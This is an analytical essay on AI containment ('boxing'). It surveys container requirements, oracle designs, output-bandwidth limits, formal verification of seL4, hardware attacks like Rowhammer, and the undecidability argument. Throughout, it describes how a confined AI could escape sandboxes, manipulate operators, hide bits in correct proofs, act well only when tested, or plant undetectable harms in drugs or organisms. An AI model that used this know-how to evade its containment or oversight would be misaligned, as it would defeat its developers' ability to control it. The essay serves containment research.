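Other engineers have started from the program in use and set a more modest goal. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy set out to design a container for testing an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can handle most of the intellectual tasks people can. They hope to test AIs that approach human ability reliably, but do not promise to hold a superintelligence indefinitely.

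They illustrate the need with an AI that is as capable as a very clever person and has been trained to get the highest possible score in a Super Mario game. Human players have found bugs in a Mario game that let them run their own code on the console, and an AI that did the same could set the score to 2,147,483,647, the largest number that fits in the game's score field. If the software around the game copies the score into a larger field, the AI could get an even higher score by also breaking out of the simulated console. It would then be running code on a server, where it might discover the internet and try to raise the scores of other Mario games.

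This AI has learned twice that breaking out of a restricted environment raises its score. Nobody gave it the goal of escaping, and it has no grudge against people.

Babcock and colleagues list six things that a container should do:

- It should block every input and output channel that the developers did not intend. This obviously includes the internet. It also includes radio interference, deleted files that remain on the disk, and anything an AI could store in one test and read in the next.
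- It should protect the logs and debugging information. If a programmer pauses the AI to look at its workings, the screen should show what the AI was really computing. An AI that controls the display can show whatever it wants the programmer to believe.
- It should support reliable checks, including *tripwires*, which shut the AI down if it does something it should not. The AI must not be able to remove them or study them closely, since it could then learn to step over them.
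- It should make results reproducible. When something odd happens, developers need to run the AI again on the same inputs, with more measuring tools attached, and see the same thing. Any randomness should therefore come from a starting number that they have recorded.
- It should allow a secure reset. The developers need to return the hardware to a clean state after each test, so the AI must never be able to rewrite *firmware*, the software built into devices. Otherwise, wiping the disk might leave part of the AI behind.
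- It should keep tests separate. If two experiments on the same hardware can signal to each other, the developers no longer know what either AI did alone.

Only the first and last items are mainly meant to stop information from getting in or out. Most of the others protect the tests from the AI. This protection is not enough to make a test reliable, because even accurate logs record only what the AI did, and it may have behaved well because it knew it was being tested.

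No software met all six requirements in 2016. People were still finding flaws in sandboxes and virtual machines. Graphics processors, which do most of the calculations for modern AI, shared memory with the host computer without the protections that ordinary processors have. Babcock and colleagues still thought that engineers could build a secure container from existing techniques and a few new parts. They wanted several layers of defence, with detectors in the outer layers, where the AI would be less likely to notice them. They also suggested testing the container by having a security researcher try to get out from the AI's position.

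They sort containment by how much it burdens the developers. *Light* containment is about as much trouble as adding a software library. *Medium* containment noticeably slows the AI or its development, and *heavy* containment makes the AI much less useful, for example by allowing it to answer only a few multiple-choice questions. They thought light containment was enough for the research of 2016 but unlikely to be enough for an AI that could improve itself.

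The three researchers want containment only as a temporary measure, which makes the engineers' job easier. But small risks add up over many tests. If each test carries an independent 1% chance of escape, the chance of at least one escape in a hundred tests is about 63%. The argument for temporary containment is therefore much stronger if the developers learn something from each test and stop when the results are bad, but weak if "temporary" means until somebody solves the rest of the problem.

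### Software built on different principles

The engineers' case depends partly on whether the flaws in today's sandboxes are inherent to computers or come from how people have built them. The computer scientist Mark Miller, with Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann, has argued for the second view. They agree with the pessimists that patching can't make today's mainstream software secure, but they think software built on different principles could be.

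They object in particular to how much power programs get by default. On an ordinary computer, a card game can often do anything its user can do, such as delete the user's photos. In a *capability* system, a program starts with no access and can use only what someone gives it. A hotel key card works the same way, since it opens one room and the gym without anyone having to list the doors that should stay shut. A programmer who forgets about network access therefore leaves the program without it, rather than leaving it open as on an ordinary computer.

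A well-designed capability system would limit what an AI gains from the flaws it finds. Babcock and colleagues warn that most machine-learning libraries were written for speed, with little thought for security, and that an AI might take over its own process through a bug in one of them. In a capability system, the AI would gain only the access the library had, which might be some memory and a share of a processor. As with Schell's security kernel, only the small part that hands out access, and the hardware under it, would have to be sound.

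Rebuilding the world's software this way would take a very long time, but a box does not have to run everyone's existing programs.

### Safeguards that people already break

Otto makes the most direct objection to the RAND report. The report lists air gaps, Faraday cages, limited bandwidth and cryptography as promising safeguards, but people have already got around such measures. The Stuxnet malware crossed an air gap. A person whom the AI has manipulated can carry information out of a Faraday cage or give away a cryptographic key, and a low-bandwidth channel may still carry what the AI needs to send. Otto thinks the report is clearly wrong to suggest that many existing safeguards might keep out even "an arbitrarily intelligent AI agent", since some of them have failed against attackers with only human intelligence.

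The best reply uses RAND's own distinction between primitives, the building blocks of security, and practices, the ways people use them. Stuxnet travelled on portable drives that people plugged in, not as a signal through empty space. A thief who talks someone into revealing a key has not broken the cipher. In both cases people used good primitives badly, and engineers can work on that problem by, for example, removing USB ports or keeping the key from anyone who does not need it.

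This answers only part of the objection, because a box is made of practices as well as primitives. But it does show where the two sides disagree. Most of Otto's examples involve a person who makes a mistake or is manipulated, and Otto thinks the RAND report is strongest on resisting persuasion. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that separate duties and approvals built into hardware can stop one deceived operator from handing over control. The engineers have a good answer to Otto if several people are much harder to manipulate than one, but not if the same trick works on all of them.

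Otto also objects that upgrades take too long. RAND wants engineers to reassess security repeatedly and thoroughly, which might take years, while an AI that can improve itself might become far more capable in much less time. A great many things also need protection, including weapons, power stations, water supplies and cars.

Proponents of containment mostly agree about the timing and conclude that the work should start early. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* page says that the tools for a crisis must be developed long before it happens. In a companion RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do about a dangerous AI that had already spread around the world. One option is to explode nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics. Covering a tenth of the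 Earth's land with a strong pulse might take about 150 explosions. Buildings could shield many of the computers, and other countries might think that a nuclear war had started. Vermeer also considers shutting down the internet and sending other AIs to hunt the rogue one, and does not expect any of these options to work reliably.

The objection about time is much stronger against protecting a whole country than against building a box. A power company cannot choose when an attacker will arrive, but the builders of a box can finish it before they switch the AI on and test it again before they put a stronger AI inside. They lose this advantage if they are in a hurry, and Babcock and colleagues worried that competitive AI projects would find the stricter forms of containment too burdensome to adopt.

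## The argument that a box secure enough to hold is of no use

Babcock and colleagues warned that their strictest form of containment would make an AI much less useful. Some critics go further and argue that a very clever AI cannot be both safely confined and useful. They think better engineering would not help much, because the danger begins when operators act on the AI's output.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this argument in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They agree that an AI's owners could easily stop it from affecting the world by burying its computers under a dozen metres of concrete and never letting anyone near them. But the AI then could not cure cancer or invent anything, and those are the things people want a very clever AI to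 do.

### Alice as the AI's hands

Suppose that the AI may talk only to Alice, who hopes to get new technology from it. If she could design the technology herself, she would not need the AI. She will therefore have to do many things she does not fully understand, and build something no human could have built alone. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the AI can then act through Alice, who serves as its "arms and legs."

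For example, Alice might ask for a microbe that digests plastic waste. The AI gives her a long string of DNA letters and instructions for growing the microbe. She can check that the laboratory has put the letters in the right order, and she can watch the microbe digest a plastic bag. But she cannot predict what else it will do after ten years in the soil, because nobody knows enough biology to work that out from the letters. If the AI designed the microbe to have some other effect, Alice will cause that effect by releasing it.

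Alice already believes she should build what the AI designs, because that is her job, so the AI does not have to persuade her of anything else. She could refuse every request to open the box and still build everything it designs. Yudkowsky and Soares do think that a clever enough AI could talk its way out, but they say that people often mistake this for their main point. Choosing someone more stubborn than Alice, or requiring three colleagues to approve each step, would not help if none of them could check the plan.

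Others have made the same point. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns of brilliant technology with undetectable "poison pills". In a forum thread called *Oracle AGI*, a contributor describes an "air conditioner" argument, in which someone builds a machine from the AI's plans and it does something other than what the AI said. Chalmers called a truly leakproof version of his simulated world "impossible, or at least pointless", because an AI must affect people somehow to be of any use or interest to them, and even watching it lets information out. He still thought an imperfect version was worth having for early AIs, which people could observe for a while before giving them any power.

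People often follow plans they cannot check. A patient swallows a pill without knowing any chemistry, but the patient has reason to think that the doctor wants the pill to work, and chemists can examine it. Alice has neither assurance, because she is using a box out of distrust of the AI's aims, and no other expert understands the design.

The argument is therefore strong when the AI may have bad aims and nobody can check what it proposes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude more broadly that people lose the safety of the box as soon as they let the AI affect the world in order to use it. That seems too strong, because a one-word answer gives the AI less power over the world than a genome does. Many answers are also much easier to check than to find. Defenders of boxing have tried to use both facts.

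### Narrowing the output channel

An oracle, a confined AI that only answers questions, already gives up a lot of usefulness for safety. In *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a safe oracle should be easier to build than a safe AI that acts. Libertarians and communists would want very different things from an AI that acts, but they could agree that an oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately. Armstrong also suggests restricting the oracle's answers, perhaps to "yes", "no" and "undetermined". This would slow down attempts to manipulate the operators, though the AI could still steer people through its answers.

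Yampolskiy's protocol for confining an AI also limits people to asking it "safe questions", which they could answer on their own given enough time. His example is a scientist with two possible cures for cancer. Each would take about three years to develop and test, and they seem equally likely to work. The scientist asks the AI which to try first.

Suppose that exactly one of the cures works. If the scientist tosses a coin, the cure arrives after four and a half years on average. A truthful AI reduces this to three years and a lying AI increases it to six, though an unlucky coin toss would also have led to a six-year wait. The AI's answer is a single *bit*, the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely possibilities.

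A good answer to the claim that a tightly restricted AI must be useless is that even a few bits can be very useful. Suppose the scientist has 1,024 compounds, only one of which works, and each takes a month to test. Testing them in random order would take about 43 years on average. The AI needs only ten bits to name the right one (2¹⁰ = 1,024), and the scientist could confirm it in a month.

The same arithmetic shows how much harm the AI could do. If people would otherwise have chosen at random, a one-bit answer can at most double the chance of any particular outcome, from a half to a certainty. Ten bits can multiply the chance by up to 1,024. Suppose that one compound on the list passes the month's test but causes liver failure years later. A random first choice would land on it one time in 1,024, but a hostile AI would choose it every time. The operators therefore have to make sure that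 even the worst option on the list is tolerable, which is easy for two options but takes a long time for a thousand.

Twenty yes-or-no answers from an AI can select one of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 courses of action. If engineers use the answers to settle twenty details of a power station, the AI has chosen one design from about a million, most of which the engineers have probably not examined. Each answer may look harmless even if the combination is dangerous.

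Ordinary prose carries much more. A 500-word reply has about 3,000 characters, counting spaces. Each character carries less information than a random one would, because English letters are partly predictable (a "q" is almost always followed by a "u"). *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), a machine learning paper, cites Shannon's estimate of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per character and uses 1 bit as a working figure. At that rate, the reply carries about 3,000 bits.

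| What the AI may send | Possible messages | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Yes, no or undetermined | 3 | 1.6 |
| A probability to three decimal places | 1,001 | 10 |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| A 500-word reply in English | about 10⁹⁰³ | about 3,000 |

The last row is only approximate. Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, used four language models to measure how predictable each character is from the text before it. Their estimate of the information per character was within Shannon's range when the models had 100 preceding characters, but in ordinary web text it kept falling slowly up to about 10,000. Long texts may therefore carry somewhat less than one bit per character. But an AI that does not have to write sensible English can send more. Scheibner and colleagues counted 93 different characters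 in their texts, and a random string of these would carry about 6.5 bits per character, or nearly 20,000 bits in 3,000 characters. Under any of these assumptions, nobody could vet every possible reply in advance the way they could vet a list of ten.

Operators can enforce a short list with a very simple program. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes a filter that passes an AI's message only if it is one of a fixed set, and replaces anything else with the same rejection. With a set of 31 messages there are 32 possible results, so each message carries at most five bits (log₂ 32 = 5), however clever the AI is. But the operators have to count everything they can observe. If they also see how many seconds the AI takes to reply, from 1 to 1,024, the delay can add another ten bits. They could prevent this by releasing every answer at a fixed time.

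Some limits are also easier to set than to keep. If an AI gives a hundred excellent one-bit answers, its operators have a good reason to allow two-bit answers, and they can remove the restrictions one at a time without being deceived.

### Taking away the reason to manipulate

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that at least one message the AI could send would eventually lead to its release, and that the AI is clever enough to find it. They propose two designs that might still be safe.

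Armstrong and O'Rourke's "low-bandwidth oracle" can choose only from a list of answers that the operators believe to be safe. If the operators are not sure which answers are safe, they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. But suppose they consider five bits safe and have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits to answer. If they ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the rest, Armstrong and O'Rourke warn, the two oracles could cooperate to send a dangerous ten-bit message, even though each half is harmless. The operators can avoid this if they can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

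They should also avoid questions where the answer makes itself true. If the oracle names the share that will rise most next week, investors may buy it and push up its price. The oracle is then choosing which share rises instead of predicting it.

The other design, the "counterfactual oracle", places no limit on the length of the answer. After the AI has answered, a random process occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the AI according to how accurate it was. The rest of the time, the operators switch the AI off with no reward and only then read its answer. In symbols, the reward is

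R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 if people read it, F is the true value, o is the AI's answer, and S is a score that rewards accuracy. When people read the answer, I is 0 and the reward is 0 whatever they do next. The AI therefore has nothing to gain by influencing them. It does best by predicting what would happen if nobody ever saw its prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. When they hid the prediction, a company made a fixed profit. When they published it, the profit became 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. As intended, the network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when its predictions were hidden, and remained wrong when they were published. An oracle rewarded for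 accurate published predictions would do better to predict 10.5 for that company, because publishing that figure would raise the profit to 10.5.

This safety restricts how the operators can use the oracle. An automatic system must be able to score the hidden answers, so the operators can ask only questions with a measurable outcome. If they ask whether a medical treatment will work, they must test the treatment whenever the answer stays hidden. They also cannot ask a second oracle the same question when the first one's answer stays hidden, because the first might predict a world in which people read the second answer.

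Both designs also assume the operators know that the AI wants only a reward for its current answer. This is a large assumption, because people box an AI when they don't know what it wants. If training has given the AI some other aim, a reward of zero will not stop it from writing a manipulative answer, and the counterfactual oracle provides no protection. The low-bandwidth oracle is still limited to its short list of answers, but it may plan across many questions.

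### Asking only for answers that people can check

Operators do not need to trust an AI if they can check its answer without relying on anything else it says. Suppose they ask for two whole numbers, both larger than 1, whose product is 8,051. Finding them by hand takes a while, but if the AI answers 83 and 97, anyone can multiply them and see that the answer is right.

Mathematical proofs now work this way on a large scale. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents it as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where researchers cannot personally check every result they use. In *Lean* (2026), de Moura, who created the language, explains that Lean relies on a small trusted program, the kernel, and that people can export a proof and have it checked independently. A proof written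 by a hostile AI has to pass the same checks as one written by a human mathematician.

In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on long-standing open problems, each with a proof in Lean, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*. According to the software company noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, the release ran to 249 pages, and a machine can re-check every formal proof. In October OpenAI released a much larger set, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems in that set, of which 63% were fully solved and 42% had a complete proof in Lean.

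These results are strong evidence that checkable answers can be useful. The AIs that produced them were not in boxes, but a boxed AI could deliver a proof just as well, and accepting it would require no more trust.

People still have to read the formal statement of each theorem, because a computer can only check that a proof proves the statement as written. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2, as 11 and 13 do. If the formal version says "by at most 2" and doesn't require the two primes to be different, the AI can pair every prime with itself and produce a proof that is correct but worthless. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

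The operators of an untrusted AI should therefore write the statement themselves, or at least examine it closely. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system called AxiomProver that translates an ordinary description of a problem into Lean, proves it, and has a separate program check every step. This is convenient for a mathematician who trusts the system, but relying on a boxed AI's translation would be risky because the checker cannot verify that the Lean statement matches the original problem.

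A correct proof can also carry a hidden message, because most theorems have many proofs and the AI chooses which one to send. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) shows how this works with a search problem. An AI is given a long row of boxes, some with prizes in them, and has to name any box with a prize. If both halves of the row contain prizes, the AI can answer correctly and still pass on one secret bit, by naming a prize box in the left half to signal "no" or one in the right half to signal "yes".

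The operators can stop this by combining the two approaches. They run the proof through the checker, look only at whether it passed, and then delete the proof. However long the proof is, only one bit reaches a person, and that is enough to show whether the AI has proved the theorem. The mathematicians lose the explanation, which is often what they wanted most. The checker also has to be free of flaws that a malicious proof could exploit.

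A correct answer can still be harmful. A fast method for finding the prime factors of large numbers would be easy to check, but it would also let anyone who had it read messages encrypted with RSA, a widely used cipher. Before asking for such an answer, the operators have to decide whether they want it to be known.

### Why a drug is harder to check than a proof

A theorem's statement captures everything its users need to be true, but nobody has such a statement for a drug. Doctors want a drug to cure the disease without any other effect that matters, anywhere in the body, for the rest of the patient's life.

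Trials check only part of this. Suppose that a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000. In a trial of 3,000 people, the chance of seeing even one case is

1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 26%.

A two-year trial cannot detect a harm that appears after ten years, however many people take part. Regulators accept such gaps partly because the flaws in ordinary drugs are accidental, and so are as likely to appear inside the tested range as outside it. An AI with harmful goals could design a drug whose flaws appear only outside that range.

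A machine can even behave differently when somebody tests it. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software detected an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. Regulators missed this for years, although the designers were ordinary engineers and anyone could buy a car and take it apart. Yudkowsky and Soares compare checking a superintelligence's invention to examining a machine built by an advanced alien race with a strong reason to trick its examiners.

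Spot checks can help when people are able to check any one answer but do not have time to check them all. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests testing a random selection of perhaps a thousand answers. The operators should choose them only after the AI has answered, so that it cannot behave well on just those questions. If all thousand are right, the operators can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the AI's answers are wrong. That error rate would be excellent for a search engine, but an AI that lies once in 100,000 answers has about a 99% chance of passing the test, and a single lie about a drug could be enough to cause serious harm.

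Operators could also ask for designs made only from parts they understand, or reject any plan that a team of human experts cannot explain to one another. This would probably exclude the most dangerous proposals. It would also exclude many of the best ones, because people would get only inventions they could understand on their own, even if they could not have come up with them.

So the argument about Alice is weak when a boxed AI produces proofs, answers to number puzzles or choices from a short, well-examined list. It remains strong for new organisms, drugs and complicated machines, which are among the things people most hope to get from a superintelligence. Boxing is also useful even if no one acts on the AI's answers, because developers can learn from how it behaves in tests.

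### Whether developers will box an AI at all

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their page with the blunter objection that developers "won't" keep an AI in a box. About fifteen years earlier, sceptics told them that nobody would be foolish enough to give a powerful AI much freedom. Now, they write, AI companies train their systems on computers connected to the internet, let them run whatever code they like, and give them access to people's email and calendars. A company that refused would lose business to a less careful competitor.

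Companies have commercial reasons to connect an AI to other software, because the connection makes the product better at its job. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* reports that the models performed significantly better when they could use tools, and describes this as a step towards a ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on its own. Suppose an AI needs to run 200 commands to fix a program. An agent connected to the computer may finish while its user is at lunch. If the AI is in a box and a person needs a minute to read and copy each command, the job takes more than three hours of that person's time.

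But these reasons apply mainly to products that a company already considers safe enough to sell. A box matters most before that stage, when the company has a new, more capable model and nobody knows much about its aims. The company could isolate that model for a month and then sell a connected version. It would lose a month's income from the model and some of its lead, but not the whole market for agents.

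There is some evidence that developers will make sacrifices of this size. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, and it spent much of the intervening time on safety work. Another developer, Anthropic, had a version of Claude in 2022 and also held it back until March 2023.

These delays count against the claim that competition rules out every voluntary sacrifice, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone will build a box. Both companies put off a release, which is different from keeping a model isolated. OpenAI, for example, let outside experts test GPT-4 before the public could use it. A delay also ends at launch, even if no one has established what the model's goals are, whereas a box has to hold until they are known.

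How much a company loses by isolating a model also depends on what its competitors do. A company that isolates its best model for a year while its rivals sell theirs may go out of business before the tests are finished. If a government required every company to isolate untested models, each would lose much less, at least to rivals under the same law.

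## Whether a computer can be made free of exploitable flaws

The filters, proof checkers and locks that narrow an AI's output are programs too, so they protect people only if the AI cannot break them. In 2008 Rutkowska wrote that nobody had the tools to show that a given program was correct. The next year researchers in Australia finished such a proof for seL4, the kernel of a small operating system. They used *formal verification*, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification and having a computer check every step.

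### How a proof differs from a test

The team's paper, *seL4*, illustrates the difference with a tiny program that takes two whole numbers, x and y. If x is less than y, the program divides x by y. Otherwise it divides y by x. A tester who tries x = 4 and y = 2, and then x = 8 and y = 16, will run every line and see no errors. But the program divides by zero and fails if x is −1 and y is 0, or if x is 0 and y is −1.

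A good tester would think to test zero in a program this short, but would probably not think of every such case in 10,000 lines. A proof has to cover every input. Anyone who tried to prove that this program never divides by zero would discover the bug when they got stuck on the case where x is negative, because nothing there prevents y from being 0.

The specification of seL4 describes what the kernel does and leaves open how it does it. For example, a kernel has to decide which program runs next. The specification lets it choose any program that is ready, while the actual code, in the programming language C, follows an order of priority. The team put a second, more detailed specification between the two and proved that each version does only what the version above it allows:

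behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours in the detailed specification ⊆ behaviours in the abstract specification.

The symbol ⊆ means "are all among". If the abstract specification never lets one program overwrite another's memory without permission, neither does the C code.

### What the seL4 proof cost and what it achieved

The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly language, which spells out the processor's instructions one by one. Designing and writing it took about two and a half person-years. The proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including nine for general tools and methods. The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take only about six. Verifying the kernel again after one change to less than 5% of the code took about a person-year.

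The team found 160 bugs by checking the C code against the detailed specification. Testing and other methods had found only 16 of them. Checking the two specifications against each other led to about 500 changes, roughly half of which fixed mistakes in the design or its algorithms. Better tools evidently catch some design mistakes, though Rutkowska had doubted that they would eliminate them.

The proof matters most for boxing because it covers every program anyone could run on the kernel, "be they benign, buggy, or malicious", including any attack program a cleverer AI could write. Later proofs show that some versions of seL4 stop a program from changing data or learning other programs' information without permission, but the operators still have to set the permissions correctly.

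According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a case in more than 15 years where the verified code departed from its specification. Over the same period, people found small defects in every kind of code that the proof left out, such as the code that starts the machine. This is what one would expect if the proof works and programmers make mistakes.

A proof can also exclude attacks that nobody has thought of. *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification*, a blog post from 2026, gives the example of an online service that adds positive numbers and has been proven to output only positive numbers. An attacker who could make the service run any code could make it output zero. That would contradict the proof, so no such attack can exist.

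This is a good answer to the complaint that defenders must foresee every trick, but it covers only attacks that would break the specification. The service could output only positive numbers, as specified, and still have a flaw that let one customer see another customer's sums.

The main limit on verification in 2009 was the size of the code. Linux has more than 30 million lines. If each line took as much work to verify as a line of seL4, not counting the work of building general tools, the proof would take almost 40,000 person-years. Size matters much less for a box, which can use a small kernel.

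### Hardware and other things outside the proof

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what has to be true for the proofs to apply. The hardware must work as the proof's model of it predicts. A few hundred lines of assembly language and about 1,200 lines of start-up code must be right. Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor must be absent or well behaved. The proof about secrets also leaves out timing, so a program might still learn something from how long another one takes.

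Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory by reading nearby rows very quickly, violates the assumption about hardware. For example, the kernel might keep a record of what the AI may do, in which a 0 means "no network access". The proof shows that only the kernel can change this record, so the 0 should stay until the kernel changes it. If Rowhammer flips it to a 1, the kernel will grant access while following its specification perfectly. The proof is still correct, but it applies only to a computer whose memory keeps what the kernel stored.

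The seL4 developers make the same point about cosmic rays, which can change a bit of memory at random. Rowhammer is worse because a program can use it to change bits on purpose. Engineers have to deal with Rowhammer outside the proof, for example by choosing memory that resists it, or by keeping the AI's data and the kernel's records on separate chips.

Hardware may have many other weak points. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015), Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, described a debate about whether anyone could build a truly secure system from existing hardware. He thought engineers would have to rebuild the hardware from the ground up. Computers contain many smaller computers with designs from the 1980s and 1990s, and nobody had rigorously re-engineered these to withstand modern attacks. Most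 devices also leak information through their timing, power use and radio emissions.

Advanced AI makes the hardware problem harder because it runs on large numbers of graphics processors or similar chips. These chips can write directly to memory and have complicated built-in software. The seL4 developers say that engineers must verify the drivers for such devices too, or the proof no longer holds. A system that runs an AI on a thousand graphics processors is therefore not fully verified just because its kernel is.

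One way around this is to verify only a small, separate computer that connects the AI to the outside. The operators would assume that the AI may already control all its own hardware, and link that hardware to the small computer by a single cable. The small computer would only pass on permitted messages, such as one of 31 fixed answers, so its software could be tiny and its hardware old and simple. Even if the AI exploited every flaw in its graphics processors, only permitted messages would get out through this connection. But the operators could no longer trust logs from the AI's side, which Babcock and colleagues wanted a container to protect, and signals might still bypass the cable.

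### The theorem that containment is undecidable

The obstacles described so far are practical, but some people think there is also a mathematical one. Manuel Alfonseca and five colleagues argue in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* that total containment is impossible in principle because of the limits of computation.

Their proof starts from the *halting problem*. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine which in every case. Suppose a program H could. Someone could then write a second program that runs H on its own code, then runs forever if H predicts that it will finish and finishes if H predicts that it will run forever. H would be wrong about this program either way, so H cannot exist.

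Now suppose that somebody had a program that could always tell whether another program would harm people. Take any program T and any input I, where T only calculates and cannot harm anyone by itself. Then write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T on the input I.
2. Do something that harms people.

The new program reaches the second step only if T finishes. In symbols,

the new program harms people ⇔ T halts on I.

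The harm detector could therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there can be no perfect harm detector either.

For example, a program might search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and wipe a hospital's records if it finds one. Nobody can tell whether this program is dangerous without settling Goldbach's 1742 conjecture that no such number exists.

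The theorem is correct. It rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every possible program, but it does not show that any particular box must leak. Many individual programs are easy to judge, such as one that prints "4" and stops, and Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people can predict some programs.

Keeping a program in a box does not require predicting what it will do. Nobody can always tell whether a program would ever finish, but switching the computer off after an hour will stop it regardless. Similarly, the seL4 proof shows that the kernel stops every program that tries to overwrite forbidden memory, so there is no need to predict which ones will try.

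The theorem also assumes that the program has an instruction that harms people. A box is supposed to remove such instructions. If the second step is to send a message over the network and there is no network, nothing happens when T finishes.

The paper's definition of containment is also stricter than the ordinary one. It requires a method that blocks the AI whenever it would cause harm and lets it act the rest of the time. A box that blocks everything lets nothing out, but it fails this definition because it also blocks harmless actions.

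The theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, because it assumes unlimited memory. A machine with finite memory must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, so in principle somebody could work out which it will do. In practice, even a small computer has far too many possible states to check.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They note that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and say that a superintelligence meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in this way. This is a strong objection to verifying the AI but a weak one to verifying the box, because its builders can restrict the box as much as they like.

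The theorem matters more when the operators have to decide whether to release the AI or carry out one of its plans, because they then want to know what will happen, and no method can always predict it. They can play safe by rejecting every plan they cannot show to be harmless, but they will then also reject many good plans. The theorem therefore supports the claim that a safe box is not very useful more than the claim that no box is safe.

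### Running the AI in encrypted form

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on data it cannot read, might reduce the need for flawless software and hardware. A toy version shows how it is possible. Choose a secret number, such as 101. To encrypt a number smaller than 101, add some multiple of 101 to it:

3 becomes 3 + 5 × 101 = 508, and 4 becomes 4 + 8 × 101 = 812.

A computer that does not have the secret can add the encrypted numbers to get 1,320, or multiply them to get 412,496. It does this without decrypting the inputs or the results. Someone who has the secret can decrypt either result by dividing it by 101 and keeping the remainder. For 1,320 the remainder is 7, which is 3 + 4, and for 412,496 it is 12, which is 3 × 4.

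This version would be easy to break, and it works only while the true answer stays below 101. Real schemes add a small random error to every encrypted number. The errors grow with each step, and repeatedly shrinking them takes a lot of computation. But any program can be built from additions and multiplications, so in principle a computer could run an entire AI this way.

Any attack the AI wrote against the surrounding software would stay encrypted and so would not work. The computer would also do the same operations in the same order whatever the AI was thinking, so the AI could not send signals by speeding up or slowing down, or choose to read the same rows of memory over and over. This would close two of the gaps in the seL4 proofs, though only if the encryption is as hard to break as cryptographers believe. A thief who copied the AI's weights could not use them without the key.

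Estimates of the slowdown range from about a thousandfold to a millionfold, so a reply that would normally take one minute would take between 17 hours and almost two years. Special hardware could reduce this, but a company that already spends billions of dollars on computing will not accept even a hundredfold increase for its main model. It might accept one for a short test of a small model.

Even if the encrypted computation added no overhead, operators would still have to decrypt the answer and read it, so the encryption would not protect them from manipulation. They could decrypt only a single bit, such as whether a proof passed a checker, but a box that needs far less computation could also limit the output to one bit.

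### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

AI has made flaws easier to find. *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* mentions that Anthropic's Mythos model has found new vulnerabilities in widely used software, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports that Mythos Preview saturated its public benchmark of escapes from sandboxes with known flaws.

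The same ability helps defenders, and the builders of a box can use it to find and repair flaws before they switch on the AI. But searching may not be enough. Suppose that a box has 100 flaws and the builders' AI finds 95 of them. If the AI in the box has a 20% chance of finding each of the remaining five, its chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

Even if the builders remove almost all the flaws, the box will probably still fail. A proof is much better here than searching for flaws, because it shows that no flaws of a certain kind remain for even a cleverer attacker to find.

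Verified software is still rare because people have had to write the proofs by hand, as *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) explains. AI is now automating some of this work. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark taken from seL4, far more than earlier systems based on language models.

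The best evidence comes from two MIT researchers, Kaashoek and Zeldovich. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how they used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system for teaching. They designed the overall approach and gave the agents about 6,000 instructions, typically 13 words long, and the agents wrote the proofs. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, though the researchers also rented several computers.

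| | seL4, 2009 | xv6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Work on the proof | About 20 person-years | 102 days for two people and their AI agents |
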